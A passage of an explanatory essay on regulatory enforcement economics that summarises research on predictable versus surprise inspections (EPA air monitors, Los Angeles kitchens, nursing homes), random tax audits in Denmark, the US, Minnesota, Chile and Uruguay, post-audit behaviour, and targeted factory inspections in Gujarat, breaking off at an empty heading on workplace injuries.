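To save money, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) lets many monitoring sites measure particulate pollution only once every six days, and it posts each year's dates in advance. In *Unwatched Pollution*, Zou (2021) used satellite data from 2001 to 2013 to compare the air around these sites on monitored and unmonitored days.

The satellite detected 1.6% less particulate pollution on monitored days than on other days, about the same as the gap between weekdays and weekends. The gap was over 7% when a county's recent pollution was close to the legal limit, and almost zero when its air had recently been good. Zou also found no gap around sites that measured pollution every day, and the gap disappeared when a monitor that ran every sixth day closed.

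The EPA judges whether counties, not individual factories, meet the limit, and a county that fails faces costly restrictions. Local governments therefore have a reason to keep readings low, and Zou found that they were 10% more likely to issue public air quality warnings on monitoring days. These warnings ask people to cut back on activities that pollute. Pollution seems to have dropped briefly on monitored days rather than moved to other days, so the schedule did produce some real reductions, but only on those days.

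The satellite passes over only once a day, at about 10:30 a.m., and measures the whole column of air instead of the air at ground level. Neither limitation would easily produce a six-day cycle. A bigger gap is that Zou could not observe how the same places would behave under a secret schedule. Without known monitoring dates, local governments and factories might keep pollution down for longer or stop trying.

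The EPA Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of the EPA's Oversight of State and Local Ambient Air Monitoring* (2025) also found dirtier air when monitors were off. Fine particle pollution was about 9% higher on the off-days of sites that operate every third day. But it was about 4% higher when daily sites were offline, which the published monitoring calendar can't explain. The office found no proof of malicious behaviour at any specific site, but it warned that factories could time their emissions and that local agencies could switch off monitors on days when they expected dirty air. It recommended giving the calendar only to monitoring agencies and their laboratories, and the EPA agreed.

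### A few hours' warning in Los Angeles

Hotels, grocery stores and food courts in Los Angeles County often contain several food businesses. Health inspectors commonly check several of them on the same day, so once an inspector reaches one, the others can guess that they are next. Makofske (2018), in *Inspection Regimes and Regulatory Compliance*, compared these same-day inspections with inspections on days when the inspector checked only one business at the site.

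The surprise inspections found 7.75% more violations and 16.3% more "major critical" violations, the most serious kind. The effect of surprise could be larger than this, because the first business on a shared day gets no warning either, and the rest probably get a few hours at most. It could be smaller if inspectors look more carefully when they have only one business to check.

During the pandemic, Maricopa County, Arizona, moved routine kitchen inspections at places such as hospitals and nursing homes to video calls scheduled in advance. Inspectors may miss more on a video call, so Makofske (2024), in *Anticipated Monitoring, Inhibited Detection, and Diminished Deterrence*, focused on five violations that inspectors test for in both formats, and still found evidence that businesses used the notice to avoid detection.

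### Nursing homes that can count the weeks

Inspections of nursing homes in the United States are unannounced but fairly predictable. State agencies must inspect each home at least every 15 months and about once a year on average, so a home can estimate when the next inspection will come from the time since the last one. Gandhi, Olenski and Shi (2026), in *Predictably Unpredictable Inspections*, found that 74% of inspections come 40 to 60 weeks after the previous one. For roughly the first 35 weeks, the chance of an inspection in any given week is close to zero. They found that the time since the last visit also helps predict inspections of mines, public housing, drug factories and New York restaurants.

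The study's weekly measure of each home's effort is based mainly on payroll records of staffing. It also includes signs of poor care, such as heavy use of antipsychotic drugs, which some homes use to restrain patients. Effort stays somewhat raised for about 20 weeks after an inspection, when inspectors may return to check that the home has fixed any problems. It is lowest in the middle of the cycle and rises again as the next inspection approaches.

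Patients' survival follows the same pattern. Having sicker patients in the middle of the cycle doesn't seem to explain this, since survival rates predicted from patients' health before admission barely change over the cycle. Effort also rises sooner in states with shorter inspection cycles, as it should if homes are responding to the risk of an inspection.

All of this comes from records of real homes. The authors had to simulate what would happen if inspections were harder to predict, using a model in which homes weigh the effort against the benefit of doing well in an inspection. The table shows their results for three kinds of timing, each with the same number of inspections.

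| Timing of inspections | Lives saved per year, compared with no inspections | Regulator's information about quality |
|---|---|---|
| Known date | 771 | 56.3% |
| Current timing | 886 | 56.3% |
| Same chance every week | 978 | 54.8% |

The information score runs from 0%, with no inspections, to 100%, if the regulator always knew each home's exact quality. Making inspections equally likely every week saves 92 more lives a year than the current timing, about 10% of the current benefit. It also lowers the information score by 1.5 percentage points, or 2.7%, because some homes go a long time without a visit. Varas and colleagues described this trade-off between incentives and information in theory.

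The model predicts this gain because effort in real homes rises quickly as the risk of inspection goes from almost nothing to modest, then more slowly after that. A modest risk all year therefore produces more effort than a high risk for a few months. In the simulations, 25% more inspections save another 226 lives a year with current timing, or 247 with a constant weekly chance of inspection. Making inspections unpredictable therefore saves about as many lives as adding 10% more of them, without hiring more inspectors.

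But a constant weekly chance of inspection would break the current legal limit of 15 months between visits. With one visit every 53 weeks on average, about 29% of gaps would be longer than 15 months, and about 14% longer than two years. If a regulator kept the limit, homes that had gone 14 months without a visit would know that one was coming.

The authors estimate the gain at 88 to 96 lives a year. That narrow range reflects uncertainty about the numbers in the model, but not about whether the model is right. For example, the model assumes that homes understand the odds of inspection and plan around them, but homes used to a quiet period after each inspection might take years to notice that it was gone.

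### How much is surprise worth?

These studies measure different things, so their results don't combine into a single number. In the two field trials, enforcement clearly worked when it was a surprise and had no detectable effect when it was predictable. The effect of surprise was closer to 10% in Los Angeles kitchens and the nursing home simulations.

Part of the reason is probably how easily evaders can work around a schedule. A fish vendor can sell hake at tomorrow's market instead of today's, and a drunk driver can take another road. A nursing home can't hire and train nurses overnight, so it has to raise its effort well before an inspection and can't drop it immediately afterwards. Unpredictable timing should therefore matter most for violations that people can quickly stop and restart. It matters less where people are already comfortably within the rules, as in the counties with clean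 air in Zou's study.

The evidence that more visits can backfire is weaker. In Rajasthan, accidents fell more at stations with more frequent checkpoints, although those estimates are noisy. More inspections also help in the nursing home simulations, but that model leaves out the possibility that homes learn what inspectors overlook. More visits seemed to work worse only in Chile, and that difference could easily be due to chance.

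Still, the Chilean vendors' tricks suggest that extra visits could do more to help evaders learn to avoid detection than to deter them. The risk is greatest when evaders are new to inspections, violations are easy to hide, and inspectors search the same way every time. Random dates don't solve this, because a vendor who knows that inspectors ignore the cooler is safe whenever they come. Inspectors would also have to change what they check, for instance by opening the coolers and fining vendors for "frozen" hake. If evaders already know all the tricks, they have little left to learn from more visits, which mainly raise their chance of getting caught.

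## What do random tax audits reveal about where people cheat?

In Chile, researchers sent mystery shoppers to find out what vendors did when no inspector was there. A tax authority can't observe hidden income this way, so it has to rely on audits. Its ordinary audits are a poor guide to evasion overall because it picks returns that look suspicious. If one return in ten hides income but half of the audited returns do, evasion looks five times as common in the audit files as it is. Ordinary audits also miss people whose returns look normal, some of whom may be evading in ways the authority hasn't learned to suspect.

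Auditing a random sample solves both problems. The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) did this about every third year from 1963 to 1988 and resumed in a less detailed form for the 2001 tax year. It uses the results to estimate how much tax goes unpaid, and tax authorities can also use them to improve the models that select returns for ordinary audits.

### The Danish experiment

The most informative random audits took place in Denmark. *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?* (Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues, 2010) examines why people pay much more tax than the deterrence condition predicts. One explanation is that conscience and social norms make most people unwilling to cheat. The other is that most would be caught if they tried.

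The Danish tax agency, SKAT, drew a random sample of 25,020 employees, including pensioners and the unemployed, and 17,764 self-employed people. It chose half of them at random and checked every item on the returns they filed in 2007. These taxpayers didn't know about the audits when they filed. SKAT left the other half alone, even if their returns would normally have led to an audit. The audits took up 21% of SKAT's auditing resources that year.

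Auditors found that people had failed to report about 1.8% of their income, and that the state had lost 2.4% of the tax it was owed. Almost all the evasion involved income that only the taxpayer reported. The table shows the share of income that people hid, with and without third-party reporting.

| | Reported by a third party | Reported only by the taxpayer |
|---|---|---|
| Net income | 0.3% | 37% |
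| Income before losses and deductions | 0.2% | 15.8% |
| Self-employment income | 0.9% | 11.6% |

These percentages come from the 2010 working paper. Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues (2011) also describe evasion in the published version as close to zero for income reported by third parties and substantial for self-reported income. Self-reported income made up 5% of all net income but 87% of the evasion that auditors found.

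The 37% figure exaggerates evasion on self-reported income because losses and deductions cancel out most of that income, making the hidden amount a large share of a small total. Someone with 100,000 kroner of self-reported earnings and 80,000 of deductions who hides 7,000 has hidden 35% of their net income but only 7% of their earnings. The 15.8% figure avoids this problem, and the gap between the two kinds of income is still very large. All these figures count only what auditors found, though, and auditors probably missed more of the self-reported income because it leaves fewer records.

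Self-employed people provide the best test of whether cheating depends on the person or on whether someone else reports the income. They hid 11.6% of the income that only they reported, but 0.9% of the income that someone else also reported, such as a contractor's fee from a firm. So the self-employed don't seem to cheat more simply because they are less honest. Measures of people's self-reported income explained about 17% of the variation in whose returns auditors corrected, while social and economic traits such as sex, marital status, church membership and employer size explained about 2%.

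Kleven and colleagues conclude that Danes evade little tax because they are unable to cheat successfully, not because they are unwilling. The evidence that they are unable is strong, although SKAT didn't choose at random which income third parties would report. But the conclusion goes too far in dismissing unwillingness. Auditors found that people had declared about 84% of their income before deductions that third parties didn't report, even though the chance of getting caught hiding it was low. The auditors may have missed some hidden income, so the true share could be lower, but conscience or an exaggerated fear of audits probably helps explain why people declared so much.

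### Why third-party reporting deters

By the end of January, SKAT has received most of the reports from employers, banks and pension funds. It uses them to fill in a tax return for each person, which it sends out in mid-March. People then have until 1 May to change it. If someone lowers the wage their employer reported, a computer can find the mismatch by comparing the two numbers. SKAT audits only 4.2% of individual returns, but it can run this comparison on all of them, so it is nearly certain to detect the change.

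This also changes the calculation for people who have both kinds of income. An employee might have a wage of 300,000 kroner that the firm reports and another 50,000 in cash. The tax rate is 40%, the penalty is half the evaded tax, and the tax office has a 5% chance of discovering the cash. Hiding the cash saves 20,000 kroner in tax if it goes undiscovered, but if it is found, the employee owes that tax plus a 10,000 kroner penalty. The average gain from hiding it is therefore 18,500 kroner.

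Suppose the employee also hides 10,000 kroner of the wage. The mismatch leads to an audit, which uncovers everything, as in Kleven and colleagues' model. The employee has to pay all the tax plus a penalty of 12,000. Even without a penalty, hiding part of the wage would be a mistake, because it would expose the cash too.

In the model, a taxpayer who cares only about the average outcome hides more income as long as

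q × (1 + s) × (1 + e) < 1,

where q is the chance of discovery, s is the penalty as a share of the evaded tax, and e is the percentage by which q rises when hidden income rises by 1%. If e is zero, this is the condition from Sandmo's account. With the numbers above, q × (1 + s) is only 0.075, so the simple model predicts that people will hide everything. But once the employee has hidden all the cash, hiding any of the wage would make q jump from 5% to nearly 100%. At that point e is huge and the employee stops.

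The model therefore predicts the pattern the auditors found, with little evasion overall but a lot in the small part of income that no third party reports. It explains why people pay most of their taxes even when fines are small and audits are rare.

The Danish data suggest that third-party reporting does more to keep people honest than withholding, where employers deduct tax from wages before paying them, as they do in many countries. People hid 0.2% of third-party reported income when tax had already been withheld from it, and 2.1% when it had not. Both rates are far below those for self-reported income.

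### Past audits and warning letters

The second stage of the experiment tested whether the threat of an audit changes what people report. A month before the 2008 filing deadline, SKAT randomly divided the employees in the sample into three groups. One third got a letter saying that SKAT would definitely audit their return. Another third got a letter saying that SKAT would audit half the people in their group, and the rest got no letter. SKAT carried out the audits as announced, though less thoroughly than the first ones.

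People who got a letter were more likely to raise the income on the return that SKAT had filled in for them, and the letter threatening a certain audit had the larger effect. The two letters were almost identical apart from the stated odds, so the difference in their effects is good evidence that people respond to the audit probability itself, and not just to the fear or sense of duty that any letter from the tax office might prompt. As the theory predicts, the letters affected self-reported income but not third-party reported income, where people already had little chance of cheating undetected.

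SKAT left the self-employed out of this stage for administrative reasons. The letters therefore show how people with relatively little to hide respond to a threat, and people with a lot to hide could respond differently.

The first round of audits had a similar effect. People SKAT audited in 2007 reported more income the following year than those it left alone, and almost all of the increase was in self-reported income. Kleven and colleagues think the audits made people expect a higher chance of detection. Some people may also have learned from the auditor that they had been making a mistake. SKAT didn't tell them the audits were part of a special study. Knowing this would have given them a reason to think another audit was unlikely. The IRS did tell people this in its older random audits, which is one reason those audits can't show how an audit changes later behaviour.

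### Unpaid tax in the United States

American data show the same pattern on a larger scale. The *tax gap* is the amount of tax that people and firms owe but don't pay on time. The IRS's *Tax Gap Projections for Tax Year 2022* (2024) puts it at $696 billion, or 15% of all tax owed. Of this, $381 billion comes from individuals who filed an income tax return on time but understated their tax. The table breaks that amount down by type of income.

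| Type of income | Information from third parties | Unpaid tax, 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Wages, salaries and tips | Substantial, and employers withhold tax | $9 billion |
| Pensions, interest, dividends and state benefits | Substantial | $22 billion |
| Capital gains and income from partnerships, some corporations and trusts | Some | $71 billion |
| Income from sole proprietors, farms, rents and other sources | Little or none | $179 billion |

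The other $100 billion comes mostly from tax credits and deductions. Sole proprietors, people who run a business in their own name, account for $117 billion, excluding farmers. That is 13 times as much as all wage earners, although wages are a far larger source of income. From random audits for 2014 to 2016, the IRS estimated that people misreported 1% of income in the first row, 6% in the second and 55% in the last.

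The 2022 figures are little help in judging whether people became more or less honest after 2016, because the IRS applied misreporting rates from the older audits to the income people reported in 2022. The IRS had planned to publish a newer estimate, for 2023, in autumn 2025 (Bell, 2026, *IRS delays release of latest Tax Gap amount*), but it still hadn't done so by mid-November 2026 (EconoTimes, *Delayed IRS Tax Gap Update Leaves $606 Billion Estimate as Latest*).

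The American 55% isn't directly comparable with the Danish figures either, because the IRS adds an estimate of what its auditors missed. According to the IRS's *Tax Gap Projections Methodology* (2024), this makes the final estimates two to four times what the auditors found. When Kleven and colleagues removed a similar adjustment from an estimate for 1992, the estimated share of income tax that Americans understated fell from 13.2% to about 4%. The Danish figure was 2.4%, so the countries were closer than their headline numbers suggest.

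Some of this unpaid tax comes from honest mistakes. But honest mistakes should often lead people to pay too much, and the Danish auditors found much less overreporting than underreporting. This suggests that many of the errors were deliberate, although auditors may look harder for missing income, and people may check more carefully for mistakes that cost them money. The Danish tax agency, SKAT, rarely fines anyone, because it is hard to tell an error from fraud. *Tax Fraud* (2026), by the US Congress's audit office (GAO), estimates that fraud costs the federal government between $116 billion and $304 billion a year, including simulated losses from undetected fraud.

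### How people get around third-party reports

Third-party reporting works well, which is a reason to expand it. But a tax return usually has other lines that nobody else reports, and people can move their cheating there.

*Dodging the Taxman* (Carrillo, Pomeranz and Singhal, 2017) studies an example of this substitution in Ecuador. Using third-party information about sales, the tax authority told some firms that they had declared too little revenue on past returns. When the authority named the amount that third parties had reported, firms that corrected their returns raised their revenue to match it. But they also raised their reported costs by 96 cents for every extra dollar of revenue, so each extra $100 of reported sales typically added only $4 to a firm's taxable income.

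Some of these costs may have been genuine. A firm that hides sales has a reason to hide the related purchases too, because large purchases with small sales would look odd. Either way, the authority collected little extra tax. Third-party reports work much better for wages than for profits, because reported wages are most of what the tax office needs to know, while profits depend on costs as well as reported sales.

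The third party can also take part in the evasion. An employer could report a wage of 20,000 kroner a month and pay another 10,000 in cash. The employee's return then matches the employer's report, so a computer comparing the two finds nothing wrong. Kleven and colleagues cite earlier theoretical work by three of them, which concludes that this kind of collusion can't last in large firms that keep verifiable business records, even with low audit rates and penalties, but may last in small ones. Many people in a large firm see the accounts, and any of them could tell the tax office, while a café owner with two employees is less likely to be reported.

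The Danish audits fit this theory. Auditors were more likely to correct the returns of people who worked in firms with fewer than ten employees, and this difference remained after controlling for self-reported income. This is only indirect evidence, since small firms differ from large ones in other ways, and an auditor who compares the return with the employer's report could miss successful collusion.

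### Evasion that random audits miss

Random selection gives every kind of taxpayer a chance of ending up in the sample, but the results still depend on the detection probability.

Random audits underestimate evasion most among the rich. Guyton, Langetieg and colleagues (2021), in *Tax Evasion at the Top of the Income Distribution*, compared the IRS's random audits with evidence from its targeted enforcement and found that the random audits missed most evasion through offshore accounts and *pass-through businesses*, such as partnerships, whose profits are taxable on the owners' own returns. An auditor may have to trace income through several layers of such businesses to find out who owed tax on it. After correcting for the missed evasion, they estimated that the share of income people fail to report rises from 7% in the bottom half of the income distribution to more than 20% in the top 1%.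 About 6 percentage points of the figure for the top 1% are sophisticated evasion that random audits don't detect.

Their explanation is that hiding income well has a large fixed cost, such as the fees of lawyers and foreign banks. Paying it makes sense only for someone with a lot of income to hide, and the rich have another reason to pay it because the IRS audits them relatively often. Frequent audits can therefore push the wealthiest evaders toward the methods that auditors are worst at finding.

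The IRS acknowledges that its estimates may be too low for both kinds of income. Its adjustment for undetected income depends heavily on how much more its best examiners find than the others do. If the best examiners find $100 of hidden income on a typical return where others find $40, the IRS can infer that the others missed $60. But if all of them miss an offshore account, their results don't differ, and the adjustment may leave the account out.

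The random samples also contain too few people with incomes above $5 million to measure their evasion reliably. Suppose one in a thousand of them hides $50 million and the rest hide nothing, so the average is $50,000. A random sample of 200 of them has an 82% chance of including no evaders and therefore showing no evasion. If it includes one, it shows an average of $250,000, five times the true figure. A larger sample would reduce this problem, but it wouldn't help the auditors find the offshore accounts.

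There is a strong case that random audits understate evasion by top earners, but how much they miss is much less certain. The IRS has already scaled up the evasion its auditors found, so a further correction could count some of the same income twice. The IRS thinks its adjustment may reasonably account for offshore and pass-through income if its best examiners can detect such evasion, but it doubts that even they can find all of it consistently.

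Findings from targeted enforcement are also hard to generalise. People whom the IRS pursues over offshore accounts are not a random sample of the rich, so researchers have to make assumptions about everyone else. Random audits are meant to avoid this problem. The law on complex businesses is also often unclear, so some of what an auditor counts as evasion may be legal. The IRS bases its estimates on the amounts that examiners recommend, and notes that the final bill after appeals and court cases may be lower, particularly for high earners and large corporations.

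Estimates of the total vary widely for similar reasons. In 2021 the IRS commissioner, Charles Rettig, said that the tax gap could reach $1 trillion a year if it included more income from cryptocurrencies, foreign sources and pass-through businesses, according to CRFB's *Primer*, a guide from a US budget think tank. The IRS's projection for that year is now $708 billion. Random audits of tax returns also can't cover people who never file. The IRS estimates what they owe from third-party reports and other records, which works poorly for people whose income nobody reports.

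## Do audit threats and past audits make people pay more tax?

A tax authority can influence what people report by warning them that an audit is likely or by auditing them. Denmark's tax agency tried both in an experiment, and reported income rose after each, but the experiment only measured this on the next return people filed. The effects could differ over time, because a warning only changes what people expect, while an audit shows them what auditors find and miss, and may convince them that the next one is years away.

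### A warning in Minnesota

In January 1995, Minnesota's revenue department sent letters to 1,724 randomly chosen taxpayers, saying it would closely examine the returns they were about to file and might also look at earlier years if it found irregularities. *The Minnesota Income Tax Compliance Experiment* (Coleman, 1996) compared these taxpayers with a control group that got no letter.

Among people with incomes up to $100,000, those who got the letter reported $1,131 more income than the control group and paid $87 more state tax, an increase of about 6%. The sample included extra business owners and low earners, and adjusting it to match the state's population reduces the gain to $41.

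The response was much larger among people with more opportunity to cheat. Those who had business or farm income and paid tax in instalments during the year paid $186 more, almost 10%, while everyone else paid $36 more. In *Taxpayer response to an increased probability of audit*, Blumenthal, Christian and Slemrod (2001) found no statistically significant effect on people without such income and payments. Similarly, the Danish letters affected only self-reported income.

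People with incomes above $100,000 seem to have reacted the other way. Blumenthal and colleagues write that the tax this group reported "fell sharply" compared with the control group. Slemrod (2002), in *Tax Systems*, suggests that these taxpayers saw the letter as the start of a long negotiation, with the tax return as their opening bid.

Suppose a business owner could defend any taxable income between $200,000 and $300,000, depending on how they treat some unclear deductions. If an audit is unlikely, they might report $250,000 to avoid attracting attention. Now suppose an audit is certain, the auditor will argue for $300,000, and the two will settle halfway between that and the reported figure. Reporting $250,000 would lead to a final figure of $275,000, while reporting $200,000 would lead to $250,000, so the owner does better by reporting $200,000.

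The evidence that this happened is weak. The comparison included only 582 high earners, counting the control group, and their incomes varied a lot from year to year. By Coleman's figures, the letter reduced their state tax by $288 on average, but the standard error was $2,482, so the effect is indistinguishable from zero. A test based on ranks, which extreme incomes can't distort, did find a drop, but Coleman calls it modest. The letter also led some high earners to report more types of income. On a part of the form for income such as interest on other states' bonds, 21% of those who got the letter declared something, compared with 13% of the control group. Blumenthal, Christian and Slemrod (1998), in *The Determinants of Income Tax Compliance*, offered the negotiation model to explain a result that surprised them, and the experiment didn't test it.

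### Chilean firms and their receipts

In *No Taxation without Information*, Pomeranz (2015) used letters on a much larger scale to study value-added tax (VAT). Firms in Chile pay 19% on the difference between their sales and their purchases. A restaurant that buys fish wants a receipt because the purchase reduces its tax bill, and that receipt is evidence of the fish seller's income. The restaurant's customers don't have this reason to ask for a receipt. Sales to consumers therefore often lack the paper trail that sales between firms leave.

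The tax authority wrote to about 102,000 small and medium-sized firms, most of them in December 2008, telling them that it had selected them at random for analysis and could summon them for an audit if it found irregularities. The median VAT payment jumped by about 12% compared with firms that got no letter, but the difference disappeared over about 15 months. Over the first four months the increase averaged 7.6%, which for the median firm was less than $3 a month. Pomeranz couldn't detect an effect on the mean payment because the largest payments varied so much.

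Other firms got a letter about the tax authority's website or one praising Chile's high tax compliance. Neither letter caused a similar jump, so firms were probably reacting to the threat and not just to hearing from the authority.

Among firms that sold to both consumers and other firms, the audit threat increased declared sales to consumers but had no detectable effect on declared sales to other firms. Pomeranz concludes that the paper trail had already deterred firms from hiding their sales to other firms. This resembles the effect of third-party reporting in Denmark, although the Chilean authority could usually see the receipts only during an audit.

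In a second experiment, the authority selected 5,600 very small firms that it suspected of evasion and gave half of them advance notice of an audit. Their suppliers, which got no letter themselves, became about 4 percentage points more likely to increase their VAT payments from a year earlier, while their customers' payments didn't change noticeably. A firm that expects an audit wants proper receipts for its purchases, which makes it harder for its suppliers to hide the sales. These results cover only about 27% of the firms, because delays and an earthquake prevented most of the audits in which the authority was to collect the names of suppliers and customers.

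### Does the stated probability matter?

If people weigh the odds as the deterrence condition assumes, a letter threatening a 25% chance of an audit should raise tax payments more than one threatening 2%. *Tax Audits as Scarecrows* (Bérgolo, Ceni and colleagues, 2017) tested this on small and medium-sized firms in Uruguay. The tax authority sent some firms a standard letter and others the same letter with an added paragraph. The table shows how much more VAT firms paid with each added paragraph than with the standard letter alone.

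| Added paragraph | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
| The probability of an audit and the size of the penalty | 7.0% | About half as much |
| Evading taxes doubles the chance of an audit | 7.1% | About half as much |
| The public services that less evasion would pay for | 5.1% | 0.4% |

In the second year, the effect of the first paragraph was no longer statistically significant. Firms that received it also paid 8.6% more in other taxes, so they didn't shift their evasion to those taxes.

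To vary the stated audit probabilities and penalties without lying, the researchers calculated them from random samples of 50 similar firms. By chance, some firms read that they had a 2% chance of an audit within three years, and others read 25%. The stated penalties ranged from 15% to 68% of the evaded tax. Differences in either figure had no detectable effect on what firms paid. The tax authority also told some firms it already considered risky that they had a 25% chance of an audit the following year, and told others 50%. Both groups responded similarly.

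Even at the highest figures, evasion was profitable on average. With a 25% chance of discovery and a 68% penalty, a firm that evades $100 of tax can expect to pay back $42. But a firm that dislikes risk should still evade less when the chance of discovery is 25% than when it is 2%. Bérgolo and colleagues calculated how much less, and their results rule out a difference that large.

In a later survey, firms that hadn't received any audit information estimated their chance of an audit at 41% on average; it was actually about 12%. Firms that had read the real figures gave lower estimates but paid more tax. Bérgolo and colleagues think the mention of audits frightened firms into paying, whatever the odds. The survey is weaker evidence than the randomly varied figures, since only about 500 firms in the two groups answered, roughly nine months after the letters. The appeal to public services raised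 payments nearly as much as the audit messages in the first year, so fear may not fully explain the increase.

In Denmark, by contrast, people responded more to a guaranteed audit than to a 50% chance of one. The findings would be consistent if people treat certainty as a special case and largely ignore differences between lower odds. It would then be hard to increase deterrence by announcing a slightly higher audit probability. The real probability can still matter, because firms that face a 25% chance will experience, and hear about, far more audits than firms that face 2%.

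### What letters can and cannot show

*Nudging for Tax Compliance* (Antinyan and Asatryan, 2025) combined the results of many such experiments. Without any message, about 25% of taxpayers complied. A simple reminder raised this by 2.7 percentage points, and a message about audits or penalties raised it by a further 3.2 points, to about 31%. Appeals to conscience or social norms added 1.4 points to the effect of a reminder. In an earlier version of the analysis, Antinyan and Asatryan found that messages worked better on people already late in paying, and less well over the long run. They also found that selective reporting of results had somewhat inflated the estimates.

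So a warning letter typically has a modest effect that fades, but this is only its added effect on people who already know that the tax office audits returns. The firms in Uruguay greatly overestimated their chance of an audit before they got any figures, and this belief may have been deterring much more evasion than the letter did. Even if a letter had no effect, audits could still be deterring almost everyone.

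Letters are also very cheap. Pomeranz estimates that those sent to Chile's smallest firms brought in up to 24 times what they cost, excluding fixed costs and any damage to the tax authority's reputation. That damage could matter, because the authority didn't do more audits to back up the letters. The letters were truthful, since the authority routinely analyses all firms, but a firm that gets several and never sees an auditor may stop taking them seriously.

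Suppose a firm thinks a warning letter is equally likely to be serious, with a 50% chance of an audit that year, or empty, with a 5% chance. After the first letter, the firm puts its chance of an audit at about 28%. If no audit follows, its estimate after a second letter should be only 21%, and if there is still no audit, 15% after a third.

The Chilean authority sent a second wave of letters five months after the first, and these worked at least as well. Pomeranz takes this as a sign that the letters' effect doesn't fade very quickly. But the second wave went to different firms, so it shows only that they hadn't heard the threat was empty. Letters could work less well on firms that are threatened repeatedly and never audited. Pomeranz doubts that such threats are sustainable in the long run and recommends combining letters with real changes in audits.

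### After an audit

Random audits are the best way to measure how an audit changes later behaviour. If an authority audits someone because their income looks suspiciously low, that income may recover the next year anyway, and the audit would seem to have worked.

*The Dynamic Effects of Tax Audits* (Advani, Elming and Shaw, 2023) studied a random audit programme in the UK covering more than 53,000 tax returns. For five years after an audit, people reported more tax than they would have otherwise, but only if their returns had contained errors. The effect lasted longer for more stable sources of income. For every £1 an audit recovered directly, this later increase brought in another £1.50 to £1.90.

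American results are similar, though less encouraging for income that is hard to check. In *Once Bitten, Twice Shy?* (2018), DeBacker, Heim and colleagues studied random IRS audits from 2006 to 2009. Audited taxpayers paid substantially more in the following years, but the increase was short-lived for income without third-party reporting. People whose incomes varied a lot soon returned to their old behaviour, and sophisticated taxpayers responded less.

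The effect of an audit wears off fastest for self-reported income, where audits are needed most. DeBacker and colleagues think this reflects how much the tax office knows about a person after an audit. If auditors find that a landlord collects $20,000 a year in rent from a flat, reporting $12,000 for the same flat two years later would look suspicious. But a builder found to have earned $80,000 can report $50,000 two years later and blame a bad year.

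### The bomb-crater effect

Some economists expected audits to make people feel safe enough to cheat more. They call this the *bomb-crater effect*, after soldiers who are said to have sheltered in fresh craters because they thought a second shell was unlikely to land in the same place.

People who feel safer after an audit are mistaken if the tax authority picks names at random each year. But if it usually leaves people alone for a few years after an audit, they are right to feel safer, as nursing homes are in the period just after an inspection.

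The field evidence on individual taxpayers is mostly against a bomb-crater effect. Reported tax rose on average after the random audits in both countries. Advani and colleagues found no response among people whose audits led to no correction, a group whose reported tax could have fallen even as the average rose. *The Deterrence Effect of Real-World Operational Tax Audits*, a study of ordinary, non-random audits, finds a lasting rise in reported income, but no improvement among people whom the tax authority didn't assess as owing tax on additional income.

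Most people whose returns pass an audit are probably honest and have nothing to change. The few successful evaders among them are the most likely to learn from an audit that they can get away with it, and they could start hiding more without much effect on the group's average. In *Audits, Audit Effectiveness, and Post-audit Tax Compliance*, Kasper and Alm found in a laboratory experiment that audits improved later compliance when they detected much of the hidden income, but worsened it when they didn't. The Chilean fish vendors may have learned a similar lesson when inspectors ignored their coolers.

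Corporations provide the best field evidence for something like a bomb-crater effect. In *Legal Enforcement and Corporate Behavior*, DeBacker, Heim and colleagues (2015) found that American corporations became gradually more aggressive in reducing their taxes for a few years after an audit, then sharply less so. They think this fits firms that update their estimates of audit risk and plan around it. Aggressive tax planning can be legal, so the study doesn't show how much of the change was evasion. But it suggests that firms with professional tax advisers are better than most individuals at judging when an audit is unlikely.

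### What a dollar of auditing brings in

Audits also raise what people pay in later years, so the money they recover directly greatly understates their value. *A Welfare Analysis of Tax Audits Across the Income Distribution* (Boning, Hendren and colleagues, 2025) estimated the full return to IRS audits, including these later payments. Two of its authors, Hendren and Sprung-Keyser (2025), put the average initial return at $2.17 for each dollar spent on audits of returns for 2010 to 2014. Using random audits, Boning and colleagues found that the increase in later payments brings in at least three times as much as the audit itself.

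Boning and colleagues estimate that an additional dollar spent on auditing the top 10% of earners yields more than $12 in total, compared with $5 for people with below-median incomes. For people between the 99th and 99.9th percentiles of income, for example, a dollar of auditing raises $3.20 at first and three times as much in later years, for a total of $12.80. The difference between income groups comes mainly from the initial audits, since the later revenue is a fairly similar multiple of the initial revenue across groups.

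The IRS cut audits by 40% between tax years 2010 and 2014, and researchers used the cut to estimate the return on the audits it gave up. They found that those audits would have brought in more per dollar spent than the average audit, because an extra audit costs less than an average one.

The later payments are the least certain part of these totals. Boning and colleagues measured them after random audits, and people whom the IRS selects for ordinary audits may respond differently. In the UK, later payments were a smaller multiple of the initial revenue, between 1.5 and 1.9, which would bring the $3.20 to between $8 and $9.30. But the estimates leave out the extra tax that people who weren't audited pay because they fear being next, and this deterrence is the main reason to audit at random.

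## Should inspectors choose at random or go after likely violators?

The IRS recovers far more per dollar spent on auditing high earners than on auditing other people, so it would lose a lot of money if it chose all its audits at random. Most inspectors have some similar information about who is likely to be breaking the rules. But evaders can learn what inspectors look for, and inspectors who visit only suspects learn nothing about anyone else.

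### Polluting factories in Gujarat

Factories in the Indian state of Gujarat must install equipment that reduces their pollution. Most have it but don't always run it. For *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the environmental regulator to double the inspection rate at some plants. They assigned the extra visits at random, while the regulator still chose where to send its other inspectors. The extra visits improved compliance only slightly.

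The regulator seems to have already known where the worst polluters were. It visited half of the plants less than once a year, while those it expected to be dirtiest could get ten visits. Microeconomic Insights' *More Precise Regulation can Lower Pollution in India*, a summary by the same researchers, reports that the extra visits found many more plants above one or two times the legal limit, but no additional plants above five or ten times the limit.

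The regulator punishes only extreme violations, sometimes by shutting a plant down. According to Microeconomic Insights, an average plant would escape punishment even if inspectors came every day. The extra visits raised the audit probability, but they don't deter a plant that loses nothing when inspectors catch it.

Duflo and colleagues fitted a model to the results to separate the effect of more inspections from the effect of choosing plants at random. In the model's simulations, inspections targeted by the regulator reduce pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones. This is strong evidence for targeting when the regulator ignores moderate violations. If the regulator fined every plant above the limit, many more plants would have reason to fear a random visit, and the advantage of targeting would probably shrink.

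The regulator still had poor information, because it judged a plant's pollution for a whole year from a couple of half-hour checks. The researchers recommend better measurement, for example with devices that send readings continuously, and milder but more certain penalties.

### Injuries at work

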